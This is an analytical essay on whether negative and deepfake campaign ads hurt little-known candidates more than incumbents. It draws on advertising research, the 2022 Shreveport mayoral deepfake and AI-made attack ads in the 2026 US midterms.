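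*A Framework for Dynamic Causal Inference in Political Science* (Blackwell 2013) analyzed Democratic incumbents and non-incumbents separately and found that negative advertising helped the non-incumbents and hurt the incumbents. This is the same asymmetry Lau and Pomper found, and Blackwell's method was designed to remove the most obvious reason for doubting it. But the non-incumbents included candidates for open seats as well as challengers.

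The method also requires the data to include everything that influences both the decision to attack and the result. An incumbent whose private polls show trouble before the public polls do will attack early, and the method will then wrongly attribute to the attack a loss that was already coming. Blackwell and Yamauchi (2026), in *The Effect of Political Advertising after Citizens United*, relaxed this assumption in a study of advertising by outside groups. They allowed each local television market to have its own fixed, unmeasured tendency to attract ads. This accounts for a campaign's knowledge that a market is friendly, but not for bad news that arrives halfway through the campaign.

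Hassell and Oeltjenbruns found that in races for Congress, both incumbents and challengers tend to start negative and mostly stay that way, while candidates for open seats tend to start and finish positive. If many incumbents attack from the first week regardless of the polls, desperation explains less of the poor results of incumbents who attack.

### What attacks cost the attacker

An election result reflects both the damage an attack does to its target and any damage it does to the attacker. Even if a challenger is very easy to hurt, an incumbent could gain nothing by attacking if voters dislike the incumbent for it.

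Lau and colleagues measured the two separately by pooling 294 findings from 111 studies, most of them American. They corrected for small samples and unreliable measurements, which reduced the average effects a good deal.

| Outcome | Findings | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in liking for the target | 31 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Change in liking for the attacker | 40 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
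| Intention to vote for the attacker | 27 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Actual votes for the attacker | 16 | −0.14 | −0.04 |

Attacks slightly lowered opinion of their targets, but they lowered opinion of the attackers at least as much, an effect researchers call backlash. The corrected effects on votes were too small to tell from zero. Lau and colleagues caution that the figures for targets and attackers do not always come from the same studies. Only ten studies compared the two directly, and their results do not show clearly which side loses more.

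The team also checked whether attacking worked better for challengers than for incumbents and found no sign that it did, which they called surprising. This weakens the case built on Lau and Pomper's results, though Lau worked on both projects. The pooled studies include many small experiments, in which a difference between challengers and incumbents could easily go undetected. Still, the learning argument would suggest that incumbents gain the most from attacks, and neither body of evidence shows this.

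One small experiment in the collection measured how an attack on a challenger affected opinions of both candidates. Chanslor showed 166 college students ads from the incumbent's 1992 Senate campaign in Oklahoma. Students who saw an attack ad liked the challenger less than students who saw a positive ad did, by 0.31, but they also liked the incumbent less, by 0.70. Their intention to vote for the incumbent hardly differed, so voting intentions alone would not have shown the harm to the challenger.

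Effects in real campaigns were smaller. *Do Negative Messages Work?* (Fridkin and Kenney, 2004) analysed nearly 100 Senate races. According to Lau and colleagues' summary, attacks on issues lowered opinion of the target by 0.03, and attacks on character lowered it by 0.07. In related work on the same elections, Fridkin and Kenney found that incumbents and challengers both lost ground when attacked, by 0.06. The summary gives this one figure for both groups, which is hard to reconcile with a large difference in vulnerability.

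Attacks on invented candidates more closely resemble the experiments with Chris, the stranger in the deepfakes, because nobody knows anything about an invented candidate beforehand. Bullock showed 451 prospective jurors ads for two fictitious candidates for a state senate. An attack lowered opinion of its target by 1.40 standard deviations, far more than any average for real senators. Across the whole collection, effects were larger for invented candidates than for real ones. That fits the learning argument, but the difference was significant only before the corrections, so it may be partly due to the small experiments in which invented candidates usually appear.

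The attackers in Bullock's study suffered too, by 1.52 standard deviations. Voters also learn about the attacker from an attack, and when the attacker is a stranger, it may be the first thing they learn. In a real Senate race, this should make attacking more dangerous for the challenger than for the incumbent. Lau and Pomper found the opposite, so something else must protect challengers or handicap incumbents.

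Research since 2007 has not settled whether attacks work. Emory Business reports that Wang, Lewis and Schweidel compared similar counties that saw different amounts of advertising in the 2010 and 2012 Senate races and found that negative ads were more effective than positive ones. Malloy and Pearson-Merkowitz (2016), in *Going positive*, found that attack ads never helped the candidates who ran them, while positive ads could widen a candidate's margin. *Negative Advertising and the Dynamics of Candidate Support* tracked polls in 80 races for senator and governor over the last 12 weeks of the campaign and found that candidates who were more negative than their opponents slowly lost support.

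Some of the disagreement may come from treating all attacks as alike. In the 2014 Senate races, attacks persuaded people when they were both relevant and rude, according to *How Negative Campaigning Influences Citizens' Evaluations of Candidates and Likelihood of Voting*. They had the most influence on people who disliked negative campaigning.

### Why challengers make poor targets

An incumbent has voted on hundreds of bills, which a challenger's staff can search for something unpopular. Many challengers have also held office, but a newcomer gives opponents much less to search. On this explanation, honest attackers have less damaging information to use against little-known candidates, but those candidates could still be harmed by it.

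Challengers also have fewer votes to lose. Suppose 35 percent of voters will back the challenger out of party loyalty, 60 percent already prefer the incumbent and 5 percent are wavering. Attacking the challenger could gain the incumbent at most five points, however badly it damaged the challenger's reputation. The challenger can win over people from a much larger group. The incumbent therefore looks more vulnerable when the effect of attacks is measured in votes, even if each voter's opinion of the challenger is easier to change.

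Incumbents who feel safe also often ignore weak opponents, since answering them draws voters' attention to them. Iida's study of the 1992 Senate elections offers slight support for this reasoning. In states with largely negative campaigns, voters were a little more willing to say how liberal or conservative the challenger was (0.08), with almost no change for the incumbent (−0.02). The attacks may have come from either side, so the result shows only that challengers become better known in hostile campaigns, which may or may not help them, depending on what voters learn.

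Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, consider the related risk that an attack backfires by making its target look like a serious contender. Their online appendix includes the 2000 Democratic primary between Al Gore, then vice-president, and Bill Bradley, a former senator. An extra 1,000 rating points of advertising, enough for the average person to see an ad about ten times, moved the vote by 2.62 points when it attacked Gore and 2.51 when it attacked Bradley. This similarity could come from the model rather than from the two being equally easy to damage. The estimates for positive ads rise and fall with each candidate's starting share of the vote, as they would in a model that assumes all ads are equally persuasive.

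When a third candidate is running, an attack can benefit the candidate who was not involved. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* reports experiments on such a contest, in which a negative ad did not hurt the incumbent it targeted. It hurt the attacker, whom people came to see as less cooperative and more extreme, and most of the benefit went to the third candidate. The lack of harm to the incumbent fits the idea that people are protected when the audience already knows about them, but the experiments had no equivalent attack on an unknown candidate for comparison.

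Favourable information also has more effect when voters know little beforehand. In Mexico, a 2007 reform equalized access to advertising slots, and *Leveling the Playing Field* compares neighbouring precincts that received different broadcasts. Ads on AM radio increased the vote for the PAN and the PRD, two parties that had been shut out, but not for the PRI, which had dominated the country for decades. Advertising worked best in poorly informed precincts, as the learning argument predicts.

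### Whether money helps challengers more

Early research on campaign spending found a similar asymmetry between challengers and incumbents. In 1978 the political scientist Gary Jacobson reported that challengers in congressional elections gained many votes by spending, while incumbents seemed to gain almost none. His explanation, which resembles the learning argument, was that voters already know the incumbent and learn little from further spending, whereas a challenger's first dollars buy recognition.

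Incumbents raise and spend most when they face strong opponents, so heavy spending goes with poor results even if the money helps. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno (1988) accounted for the quality of the challenger, used earlier spending to predict current spending, and argued that incumbents also gain substantially from spending. Steven Levitt (1994) compared House races in which the same two candidates met more than once and found that spending made very little difference for either. Alan Gerber (1998) found that spending helped incumbents and challengers about equally in Senate elections.

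The difference between challengers and incumbents in the effect of spending shrank or vanished under several better methods, but the difference in the effect of attacks remained under Blackwell's. Even where spending helps both equally, incumbents usually have more to spend. *Estimating a Dynamic Game of Political Advertising* (2023), a dissertation on Senate races from 2000 to 2018, estimates that incumbents have a substantial fundraising advantage and that positive advertising helps both kinds of candidate about equally, so the extra money gives incumbents a further electoral advantage.

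Jacobson's finding is about what candidates gain by becoming known. It does not show that attacks harm unknown candidates more, although voters' lack of information could produce both effects.

### When the attack is forged

The first explanation for challengers' relative safety does not apply to fakes. A forger can show a first-time candidate taking a bribe even if the candidate has never held office.

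A fake cannot take away supporters a challenger never had, so in a lopsided partisan race it may change few votes even if many viewers believe it. It could change many more votes in a primary or a nonpartisan contest, where loyalties are weaker. It could also harm the candidate's job or friendships, which a study of vote shares would not measure.

Backlash depends on voters knowing whom to blame. Candidates for federal office in the United States must appear in their own ads and state that they approve of the message. That rule doesn't apply to an anonymous account posting a fake, and the candidate who benefits can deny knowing about it. If backlash is the reason incumbents don't benefit from attacking challengers, they could benefit from anonymous attacks.

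Outside groups also let a candidate keep some distance from an attack, but that does not guarantee success. In the Senate races that Wang and colleagues studied, negative ads from political action committees did not work, while the candidates' own did. This may be because voters discount a message when they do not know or trust its source. A fake avoids that problem if viewers take it for a genuine recording of the target.

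Some attacks make people like the target more. During the 1993 Canadian election, Haddock and Zanna measured students' opinions before and after a set of controversial attack ads. Liking for the attacker fell by 0.32 and liking for the target rose by 0.35. Voters who learn that someone has forged a video of a challenger may also sympathize with the challenger, and an unknown candidate might gain a good deal from the coverage. But that requires reporters to care about the race, and news of the forgery to reach the people who saw the video.

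Lau and colleagues note that an attack in a Senate race almost always provokes a counterattack. In Blackwell's early data, Democrats who counterattacked within three weeks did about 9 points better than those who followed his comparison strategy, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The target of an anonymous fake can deny it but has no known attacker to attack in return.

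## The Shreveport mayoral race of 2022

One of the first deepfakes in an American election campaign appeared on television in Shreveport, Louisiana, in October 2022. It targeted the incumbent mayor, Adrian Perkins, and he knew who had attacked him.

The 30-second ad opens with Perkins sitting in a classroom when a voice on the intercom calls him to the office, according to 710 KEEL, a local radio station. The principal asks if he knows why he is there, and Perkins guesses that it's about a job offer. Instead, the principal scolds him for failing to keep communities safe and create jobs. An actor played Perkins, and the ad's makers put Perkins's face over the actor's.

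The ad came from People Over Politics, a political action committee. Perkins told the Louisiana Radio Network that its funder was a New Orleans developer, Anthony Marullo III. Jeremy Alford, who edits the newsletter LaPolitics, said Marullo had bought property in Shreveport and become disgruntled with the city's leaders.

The makers labelled the ad as the work of "deep learning computer technology", but the disclaimer appeared only briefly, in a corner of the screen. Few viewers probably needed it. A commentator for Talk Radio 960, another Louisiana station, called the ad an obvious parody and wrote that no reasonable person could believe a principal had summoned the mayor. Viewers might have believed the accusation about crime and jobs, but Perkins's opponents were making that anyway.

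### A ten-way race

The ad was airing by 18 October, a week before early voting began and three weeks before election day, 8 November. Louisiana puts candidates of all parties on one ballot, and if nobody wins a majority, the top two meet in a runoff. Ten people ran for mayor, and five of them won about 98 percent of the vote.

| Candidate | Party | Cash at the end of September | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
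| Tom Arceneaux | Republican | $207,000 | 14,709 | 28.5% |
| Greg Tarver | Democrat | $389,000 | 12,202 | 23.6% |
| Mario Chavez | None | $44,000 | 9,458 | 18.3% |
| Adrian Perkins | Democrat | $65,000 | 9,090 | 17.6% |
| LeVette Fuller | Democrat | about $15,000 | 5,029 | 9.7% |

Arceneaux won the December runoff against Tarver by 56 percent to 44. Only 30 percent of registered voters took part, according to the Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Shreveport elects Arceneaux as first Republican mayor in over 20 years* (2022).

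Perkins told Swenson and colleagues in 2024 that the ad was powerful and resonated with voters, and that it was one of many reasons he lost. A later machine-written summary in the OECD's *Deepfake Campaign Ad Uses AI to Defame Shreveport Mayor* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the ad's contribution to his defeat as fact.

### How much the ad could have cost him

Perkins was in trouble long before October. As soon as he took office, he changed the city's insurance carriers, which cost the city money and reduced its coverage. He later admitted, "I stubbed my toe." When he launched his re-election campaign, he acknowledged that people had called him a disappointment, and answered that he had led the city through a pandemic, an economic crisis and civil unrest. He then had to spend more than $70,000 of campaign money on a court fight to stay on the ballot.

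A column in The Hayride, a conservative site about Louisiana politics, used finance reports for a period ending in September to predict a runoff between Arceneaux and Tarver, with Perkins third. Perkins came fourth, 368 votes behind Chavez. He would have needed 3,113 more votes to reach the runoff, about 6 percent of all those cast, or half as many if they had all come from Tarver.

Ads generally move more votes in races for lower offices than in presidential ones, but the average effect in Hewitt and colleagues' survey tests was only 1.2 to 2.3 points, among people who had just watched the ad. An average ad could therefore have pushed Perkins from third place to fourth. It would have needed several times that effect to keep him out of the runoff, unless nearly all the voters it put off went to Tarver.

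The political scientist Jeffrey Sadow (2022), in *Greg Tarver Is Almost Assuredly Your Next Mayor In Shreveport*, analysed the first-round results by precinct. He used regression to estimate how a candidate's share of the vote changed with one group's share of registered voters, holding the other groups' shares constant. Black Democrats strongly favoured Tarver, and Republicans favoured Arceneaux. No group disproportionately supported Perkins, and Republicans and white Democrats were less likely to vote for him. Sadow blamed Perkins's "lackluster performance in office" and did not mention the ad.

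Sadow had been a harsh critic of Perkins, and precinct results can't show why individuals voted as they did. He also concluded from his analysis that Arceneaux was highly unlikely to win the runoff. But the pattern he found is what one would expect for an unpopular mayor, whether or not there had been a deepfake.

Shreveport's voters had already rejected a sitting mayor in 2018, when Perkins, who had never held political office, beat Ollie Tyler by 64 percent to 36. His first-round vote fell from 17,528 that year to 9,090 in 2022, and it is hard to attribute much of that drop to one ad that ran for three weeks.

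The ad's effect probably can't be determined. All of Shreveport is in one television market, the 91st largest in the country, so there was no comparable group of voters in the city who could not have seen it. KEEL reported that the ad had gone viral in the area, but the number of people who watched it is unknown.

The case also doesn't fit the claim that unknown people are the most exposed. After four years as mayor, Perkins was familiar to most of the city, and the ad's message was close to what many voters already thought of him. Under the learning model, both facts should have kept the damage small. He resembled an obscure candidate only in his resources, since two of his challengers had far more money.

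### Party labels

Perkins's race illustrates how people choose when they have little information. *Shreveport Mayor Forums Do Little To Move Needle*, another column by Sadow, described three televised forums on successive nights in which candidates had less than a minute for each answer. Voters who had seen all three might still have struggled to tell five candidates' policies apart, and in such races people fall back on voting shortcuts.

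The strongest of these is usually party. *Teams Without Uniforms* (Schaffner, Streb and Wright, 2001) compared city and state legislative elections with and without party labels on the ballot, including places that had changed from one system to the other. Fewer people voted when there were no labels, and voters relied less on party and more on whether a candidate was the incumbent.

A party label limits the harm a fake can do to a candidate if voters who abandon him would have to vote for the other party. It gave Perkins almost no protection in Shreveport, because Democrats who were tired of him could vote for another Democrat, Tarver or Fuller. In precincts where Republicans and white Democrats together made up less than a tenth of registered voters, Tarver won an average of 44 percent of the vote. Party loyalty didn't decide the runoff either, since a Republican won even though fewer than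 a quarter of the city's voters were registered Republicans.

In a nonpartisan race, where the ballot lists no party, a forger could mislead voters about a candidate's party. For example, a fake clip could show a school board candidate praising a national politician whom most local voters detest. Viewers would have little reason to doubt the clip, because it would not look like a scandal and, if the candidate had never held office, nothing obvious would contradict it.

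### A familiar name

People also tend to favour a name they have seen before. *Name Recognition and Candidate Support* (Kam and Zechmeister, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which a computer flashed a candidate's name too briefly for participants to notice, which made them more likely to support that candidate. This seems to have been mainly because they thought a candidate with a familiar name had a better chance of winning. The advantage disappeared when participants learned who the incumbent was.

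They then tried it outside the laboratory, during a county election in Tennessee, by putting up yard signs for an invented candidate, Ben Griffin, on a road that some parents used to reach a primary school. A few days later they asked parents to pick their top three from a list of names. Nearly a quarter of those who drove past the signs chose Griffin, almost 10 percentage points more than among parents who used another road.

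The signs contained nothing negative about Griffin. A fake spreads a candidate's name along with an accusation, and the two could have opposite effects. Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, found a similar pattern in book sales. A bad review in *The New York Times* reduced the sales of established authors by about 15 percent but increased those of little-known ones by about 45 percent. The researchers attributed the increase to readers remembering the name after they had forgotten the criticism.

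If bad publicity affected votes as it does book sales, a clumsy smear might help an obscure challenger. I would not rely on this for a serious accusation, since people are less likely to forget a claim that a candidate took a bribe than a bad book review. The effect also requires a name that voters don't yet know, and they already knew Perkins's.

### Looks

Alexander Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed people photographs of the winner and the runner-up in US congressional races and asked who looked more competent. They discarded the answers of anyone who recognized a face. The candidate whom most participants thought more competent had won 71.6 percent of the Senate races and 66.8 percent of the House races, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. When participants saw the Senate candidates for only one second, the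 candidate they chose had won about 68 percent of the time.

That does not prove that looks win votes. Parties may, for example, recruit more impressive people for the seats they expect to win. Lenz and Lawson's *Looking the Part* (2011) gets around this problem by comparing different voters in the same 2006 races for senator and governor. Among poorly informed people, a 10-point advantage in ratings of a candidate's looks went with nearly 5 points more support from those who watched a lot of television and about 1 point more from those who watched little. The candidates were the same for both groups, so recruitment can't explain the difference.

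A fabricated image reaches voters in the same way as a candidate's real looks, and can change how the candidate appears to them. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) blended photographs of politicians with participants' own faces, and the participants did not notice. In the week of Florida's 2006 election for governor, a national sample clearly preferred whichever of the two candidates had been blended with their own face. Both candidates were unfamiliar to most participants. The same test with George W. Bush and John Kerry, a week before the 2004 presidential election, swayed independents and weak partisans but not strong partisans. In a third experiment, with possible candidates for 2008, party and policy mattered more than the blended faces, but the faces had a significant effect for unfamiliar candidates.

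This is some of the best evidence that altered images have more influence when people know less about the person in them. But these images were flattering and showed nobody doing anything wrong. The Perkins ad used his appearance more crudely, portraying the mayor as a pupil in trouble. That could make him look immature even to viewers who knew it was a joke, though nobody measured whether it did.

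Candidates can also use the technique on themselves. Swenson and colleagues mention a Republican candidate for the Tennessee state senate whose AI-generated headshot made him look slimmer and younger. Voters who had never met him would have had little chance of noticing.

### When shortcuts mislead

Many political scientists have argued that shortcuts let people with little information vote much as they would if they knew more. Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, tested this in mock presidential campaigns. Headings about invented candidates scrolled down a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read before they disappeared. The researchers used the clicks to see when someone relied on one of five shortcuts: party, ideology, endorsements, poll standings or looks. They counted a vote as correct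 if it went to the candidate who best fitted the participant's own values and priorities.

Lau and Redlawsk found that almost everyone used shortcuts at some point, especially when the choice was complicated, as it would be with ten candidates for mayor. Shortcuts generally made people who knew a lot about politics more likely to vote correctly and novices less likely to. Lau and Redlawsk also described a situation in which shortcuts misled the experts.

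The candidates' labels and endorsements in these experiments were genuine, so the novices made mistakes even with accurate cues. Forged cues should mislead people more. An invented endorsement by a local pastor or a fake poll would fool both experts and novices unless they checked, and in a race for county office there may be nowhere to check. Such forgeries would also be less likely to attract a reporter, because they would harm the target without showing any scandal.

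### Money, time and staff to reply

Perkins said he did not have the money or staff to counter the ad. His campaign's filing, in the Louisiana Board of Ethics' *Candidate's Report* (2022), shows that the campaign had $80,118.94 on 19 October, the day after the ad was in the news. In the previous three weeks it had spent only $4,351.06, all on one purchase of advertising, and it had enough money left for 18 more of the same size.

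Some of that money may already have been committed, and Tarver had reported almost five times as much. Perkins could have paid for a reply, but only by giving up something else. As he put it, "You had to pick and choose where you put your efforts." At the time he saw the ad as a typical dirty trick, and his small team decided to ignore it and keep campaigning.

Ignoring the ad may have been sensible, because a reply would have reminded people of a funny attack on his record on crime, and there was no false event to deny. A realistic fake of a bribe would have left him with a much harder choice and very little time. More than 26 percent of first-round voters cast their ballots early, between 25 October and 1 November, and a denial that took two weeks to produce would have come too late for all of them.

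Swenson and colleagues report that a local campaign may have a handful of staff, while competitive US House and Senate campaigns may have dozens and a presidential campaign can end up with thousands. Larger campaigns aren't necessarily prepared, though. In 2025, over a dozen members of Congress from both parties told reporters for NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared* that they had no emergency plan for an election deepfake. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican whose staff had already found fakes of him online, said he had no protocol. The reporters did not ask candidates for mayor or county clerk, but it seems unlikely that many of them have prepared if members of Congress have not.

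Matt Hodges of DigiDems, a group that supplies Democratic campaigns with technical staff, recommended channels for quickly sending voters verified footage. He also told NOTUS that having almost no online presence is the worst position for a campaign, because a fake can then become the voice people know. This matches Kramer and colleagues' result with labelled photographs. Most first-time candidates could record ordinary footage of themselves at little cost.

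A quick denial also takes little effort. In 2025 a recording that cloned Mayor Tim Keller's voice circulated online in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and City Desk reported that his campaign called it a deepfake and "completely false". State law was less help, because New Mexico's 2024 ban on deceptive AI-made media of candidates applied only if a fake was reasonably likely to deceive a voter, which legal experts told City Desk would be hard to prove in court.

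Keller and Perkins were both mayors of sizeable cities with reporters who covered them. In Shreveport, radio stations explained the same week that the ad was a deepfake, and Perkins named its funder on a statewide network. Candidates for lesser offices often have no such outlet. Hayes and Lawless (2018), in *The Decline of Local News and Its Effects*, followed the same Americans between 2010 and 2014 and found that where newspapers cut their coverage of US House elections, people came to know less about those races and took less part in them. Cuts in coverage therefore leave voters with less information to help them judge a fake, and its target with fewer ways to answer it. A school board candidate in a county without a newspaper might have to tell voters about the fake in person, including some who had not heard of it.

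## AI-made attack ads in the 2026 US midterm elections

AI-made attack ads were a novelty when one ran in Shreveport, but by 2026 they were running in most American states. The November midterms therefore offer evidence about whom attackers choose to fake when a convincing clip costs very little to make, which an experiment cannot provide.

The best counts come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a research group that tracks political advertising. Its staff searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed up on news reports of AI-made ads, and looked for deepfakes and other AI visuals among the ads they were already tracking. They used estimates of each ad's cost from AdImpact, a company that also monitors political advertising.

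| Date of count | Ads | Spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 52% | 70% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 73% | 81% |

The October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which adds that the ads had run in 34 states. In all of the 2024 election cycle, the project had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a total of $187 million, citing the journalism institute Poynter, and reported that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million is less than 3 percent of the $7 billion that advertisers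 had spent on the midterms by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

Some of the growth between May and September comes from better searching, because the project's coders had only just begun to flag suspected AI ads in May. But the technique was also spreading, as 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April.

The project calls its figures an undercount, because no federal rule requires a label and AI use is often hard to detect. The team misses less obvious uses, but Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, said it could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor of Maine on the back while the candidate holds a pile of cash.

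The fakes they miss are probably not a random sample. Journalists mostly report fakes in the races they cover, and a video that a candidate posts for free on social media has no spending to record. A believable fake of a candidate for county commissioner, the case that worries people like Senator Warner, is about the least likely kind to be counted.

### Whom the attackers chose

Nobody seems to have published a count of the targets by incumbency or fame. The Wesleyan Media Project sorts ads by sponsor, cost and label, and its total includes ads that use AI without faking a real person. For instance, Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor of New York released an AI ad about a Tooth Fairy who can no longer afford to give children money.

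Reporters' examples give a rough idea of who was targeted. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) and *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) together name nine candidates in the November elections who faced AI-made attacks.

| Target | Office | Status | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff | US senator, Georgia | Incumbent | Senate Leadership Fund |
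| Kathy Hochul | Governor, New York | Incumbent | Her opponent and groups allied with him |
| Josh Shapiro | Governor, Pennsylvania | Incumbent | His opponent |
| Rebecca Cooke | US House, Wisconsin | Challenger | The incumbent |
| Vikki Goodwin | Lieutenant governor, Texas | Challenger | The incumbent |
| Jessica Bichler | State senate, North Carolina | Challenger | The incumbent |
| James Talarico | US Senate, Texas | Open seat | His opponent and outside groups |
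| Abdul El-Sayed | US Senate, Michigan | Open seat | Front Line Action, an outside group |
| Zach Dembo | US House, Kentucky | Open seat | No Going Back PAC, an outside group |

The nine candidates are split evenly among incumbents, challengers and candidates for open seats, but this is a coincidence of which cases two reporters chose to mention. The list still shows that attackers targeted both unknown and famous candidates. Six of the nine were running statewide, and only Bichler was running for an office below the statewide or US House level.

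All nine targets are Democrats, which makes any pattern among them hard to interpret. Republicans paid for most of the ads, so in a general election most targets would be Democrats regardless of who was easiest to hurt. Republicans were defending 22 of the 35 Senate seats at stake, so most of the Democrats they could attack were not sitting senators. Even an attacker who picked targets at random would have hit more newcomers than incumbents.

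Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, attributes the party gap to voters' attitudes rather than to the ads' targets. In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says Republican voters are more likely to react to AI ads neutrally or favourably because Republican leaders such as Donald Trump openly support the AI industry.

The incumbent openly used fakes against each of the three challengers on the list. Research on Senate races found that incumbents who attacked tended to lose ground. Three cases are too few to show whether AI has changed that, but these incumbents evidently did not expect the fakes to hurt their campaigns.

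### Cooke: a challenger whom voters already knew

*AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) describes the contest between Cooke and Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman, as the state's closest House race. Cooke was the challenger, but she was already familiar to voters, having narrowly lost to Van Orden in 2024. His spokesperson complained that she had been lying to voters for "three campaign cycles".

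After Cooke won the Democratic primary in August, Van Orden said a Washington elite had "anointed" her. He then used Grok, the AI model built into X, to make a video of a red-haired, freckled young woman who strongly resembled Cooke. The woman calls herself "the Anointed One" and orders "peasants" to vote for her. In another video Van Orden posted in August, a fake Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and to give free healthcare to everyone in the country illegally.

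Few viewers can have believed that Cooke said either thing in those words. The second clip is more dangerous because it attaches a policy to her. Her campaign says she rejects the positions in it, but a viewer who doesn't know her views on healthcare could dismiss the remark about corruption as a joke and still think she holds a cruder version of the healthcare opinion. Many swing-state voters did not know even Kamala Harris's position on Social Security, so many voters must not know a House candidate's policies.

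Van Orden's campaign defended the first video as satire and pointed out that a disclaimer appeared directly below it. That disclaimer would be lost if somebody downloaded the clip and posted it elsewhere. Wisconsin has required campaign ads to disclose AI-generated content since 2024, but van Wagtendonk reports that the requirement does not cover social media posts.

Cooke called the video "nasty mudslinging" and urged Congress to pass a bill against deceptive AI in elections. At the end of September, her lawyers sent Van Orden a letter demanding that he stop. He answered with an AI video of a duck wearing a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt and yelling "cease and desist". Wisconsin's public radio network and a national news site both reported Cooke's response, but it also gave Van Orden material for another joke.

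### Talarico: fakes made from real quotations

Talarico was a state representative when he ran for the Senate, and fakes of him came from at least three sources. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out posts from X. Talarico wrote the posts but never read them on camera (PolitiFact, 2026). In June the group Citizens for Sanity posted AI ads about him on X.

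The best-known fake came from the campaign of Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent. In it, Talarico scribbles in a Bible with a crayon and says that God was non-binary, was not a Christian and created six genders. Walker reports that Paxton mixed real statements by Talarico with inaccurate ones.

That mixture gets around the protection that Nancy Pelosi's public record gave her against implausible fakes. Paxton's ad exaggerated things Talarico had said, so a viewer who checked would have found something similar. The ad is also harder to deny than a complete fabrication, because the candidate must explain which parts he said and why.

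Talarico told NBC that as a legislator he had tried to ban AI deepfakes of candidates, and that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". A spokesperson told PolitiFact that Paxton and his allies were distorting Talarico's likeness because they could not win on the facts. Texas law did not require advertisers to label the fakes. A 2025 bill described by The Texas Tribune would have required disclosure in political ads with AI or substantially altered images, but it did not become law.

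By the autumn, nearly all Texans who followed politics must have known of Talarico. Advertisers spent $96 million on the race in the two weeks to 11 October and $89 million in the next two weeks. He won, although only about a third of the later sum favoured him.

### Ossoff: the incumbent in the salon

Georgia voters already knew Ossoff well when he ran for re-election, because he had been through two of the most expensive campaigns in American history. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican congressman seeking his seat, released an ad in which a fake Ossoff says he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

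In the autumn of 2026 the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of deepfake ads showing Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup, and said that he "talks pretty" but has "an ugly record". They did not disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law does not require them to.

The accusation was based on spending that newspapers had reported, and only the pictures were invented. Viewers who believed the pictures would wrongly think a camera had caught him in the salon. The Collins ad went further by making him appear to say things that imply contempt for farmers.

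Ossoff told C-SPAN, the television channel that covers Congress, that the ads should come down immediately. Advertising on his side was a far more effective reply. In the two weeks to 25 October, Republican groups sharply cut their spending in Georgia, and 93 percent of the money spent on ads in the race favoured the Democrats. Viewers who saw the fake video of Ossoff under a hairdryer probably also saw many more ads praising him.

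Dembo was much closer than these three to the unknown target that the learning argument describes. He was running for the House in Kentucky's 6th district, and one ad showed several fakes of him. He told Solender that he had been ready for lies about his record but not for lies about how he looked.

Dembo's complaint matters more for an unfamiliar candidate than for a famous one. Georgians can compare a fake Ossoff with their many memories of the real one. A voter who first sees Dembo in a fabricated attack ad learns what he looks like from the fake, and research on candidates' faces suggests that looks have some influence on poorly informed voters. The fake can have that effect without showing him doing anything scandalous.

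### Why the results reveal so little

Talarico's victory does not show that the fakes of him were harmless. He would still have won if they had cut a five-point lead to four.

Comparing candidates who faced fakes with candidates who did not would give a biased estimate of how fakes affect election results. Attackers spend money on opponents who might win, so the candidates they target are likely to be stronger than average. Those candidates could win more often than others even if every fake hurt them. The bias runs the other way when an attacker uses fakes to defeat an already weak opponent.

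Polls taken before and after an ad are too imprecise to measure its effect. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a candidate's support is about 3 points, and on the change between two such polls it is more than 4. Hewitt and colleagues measured average effects smaller than that for lower offices. Reducing the margin of error on the change to one point would require interviewing about 19,000 people for each poll, and the pollster still could not separate the ad's effect from that of everything else that happened in between.

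A better method would be to compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, as Vavreck and others did for ordinary ads. This would suit the fakes that ran on television in only some parts of a state. It would not work for Van Orden's videos, which anyone in the district could see on X.

The race that best fits the claim about little-known people was a school board election near Columbus, Ohio, not a midterm contest. Tiffany Hsu reports in The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* that three Republican-endorsed men published AI clips that showed their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. The men lost. Some people saw the clips as dangerous deception, and others saw them as a bit of fun.

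That is only one race, and the women might have won by more without the fakes. But it shows that fakes don't guarantee a win in a low-profile race. Voters may have known as little about the men as about the women, and the clips could have hurt both sides, as the attacks did in Bullock's study of invented candidates.

### Following the money

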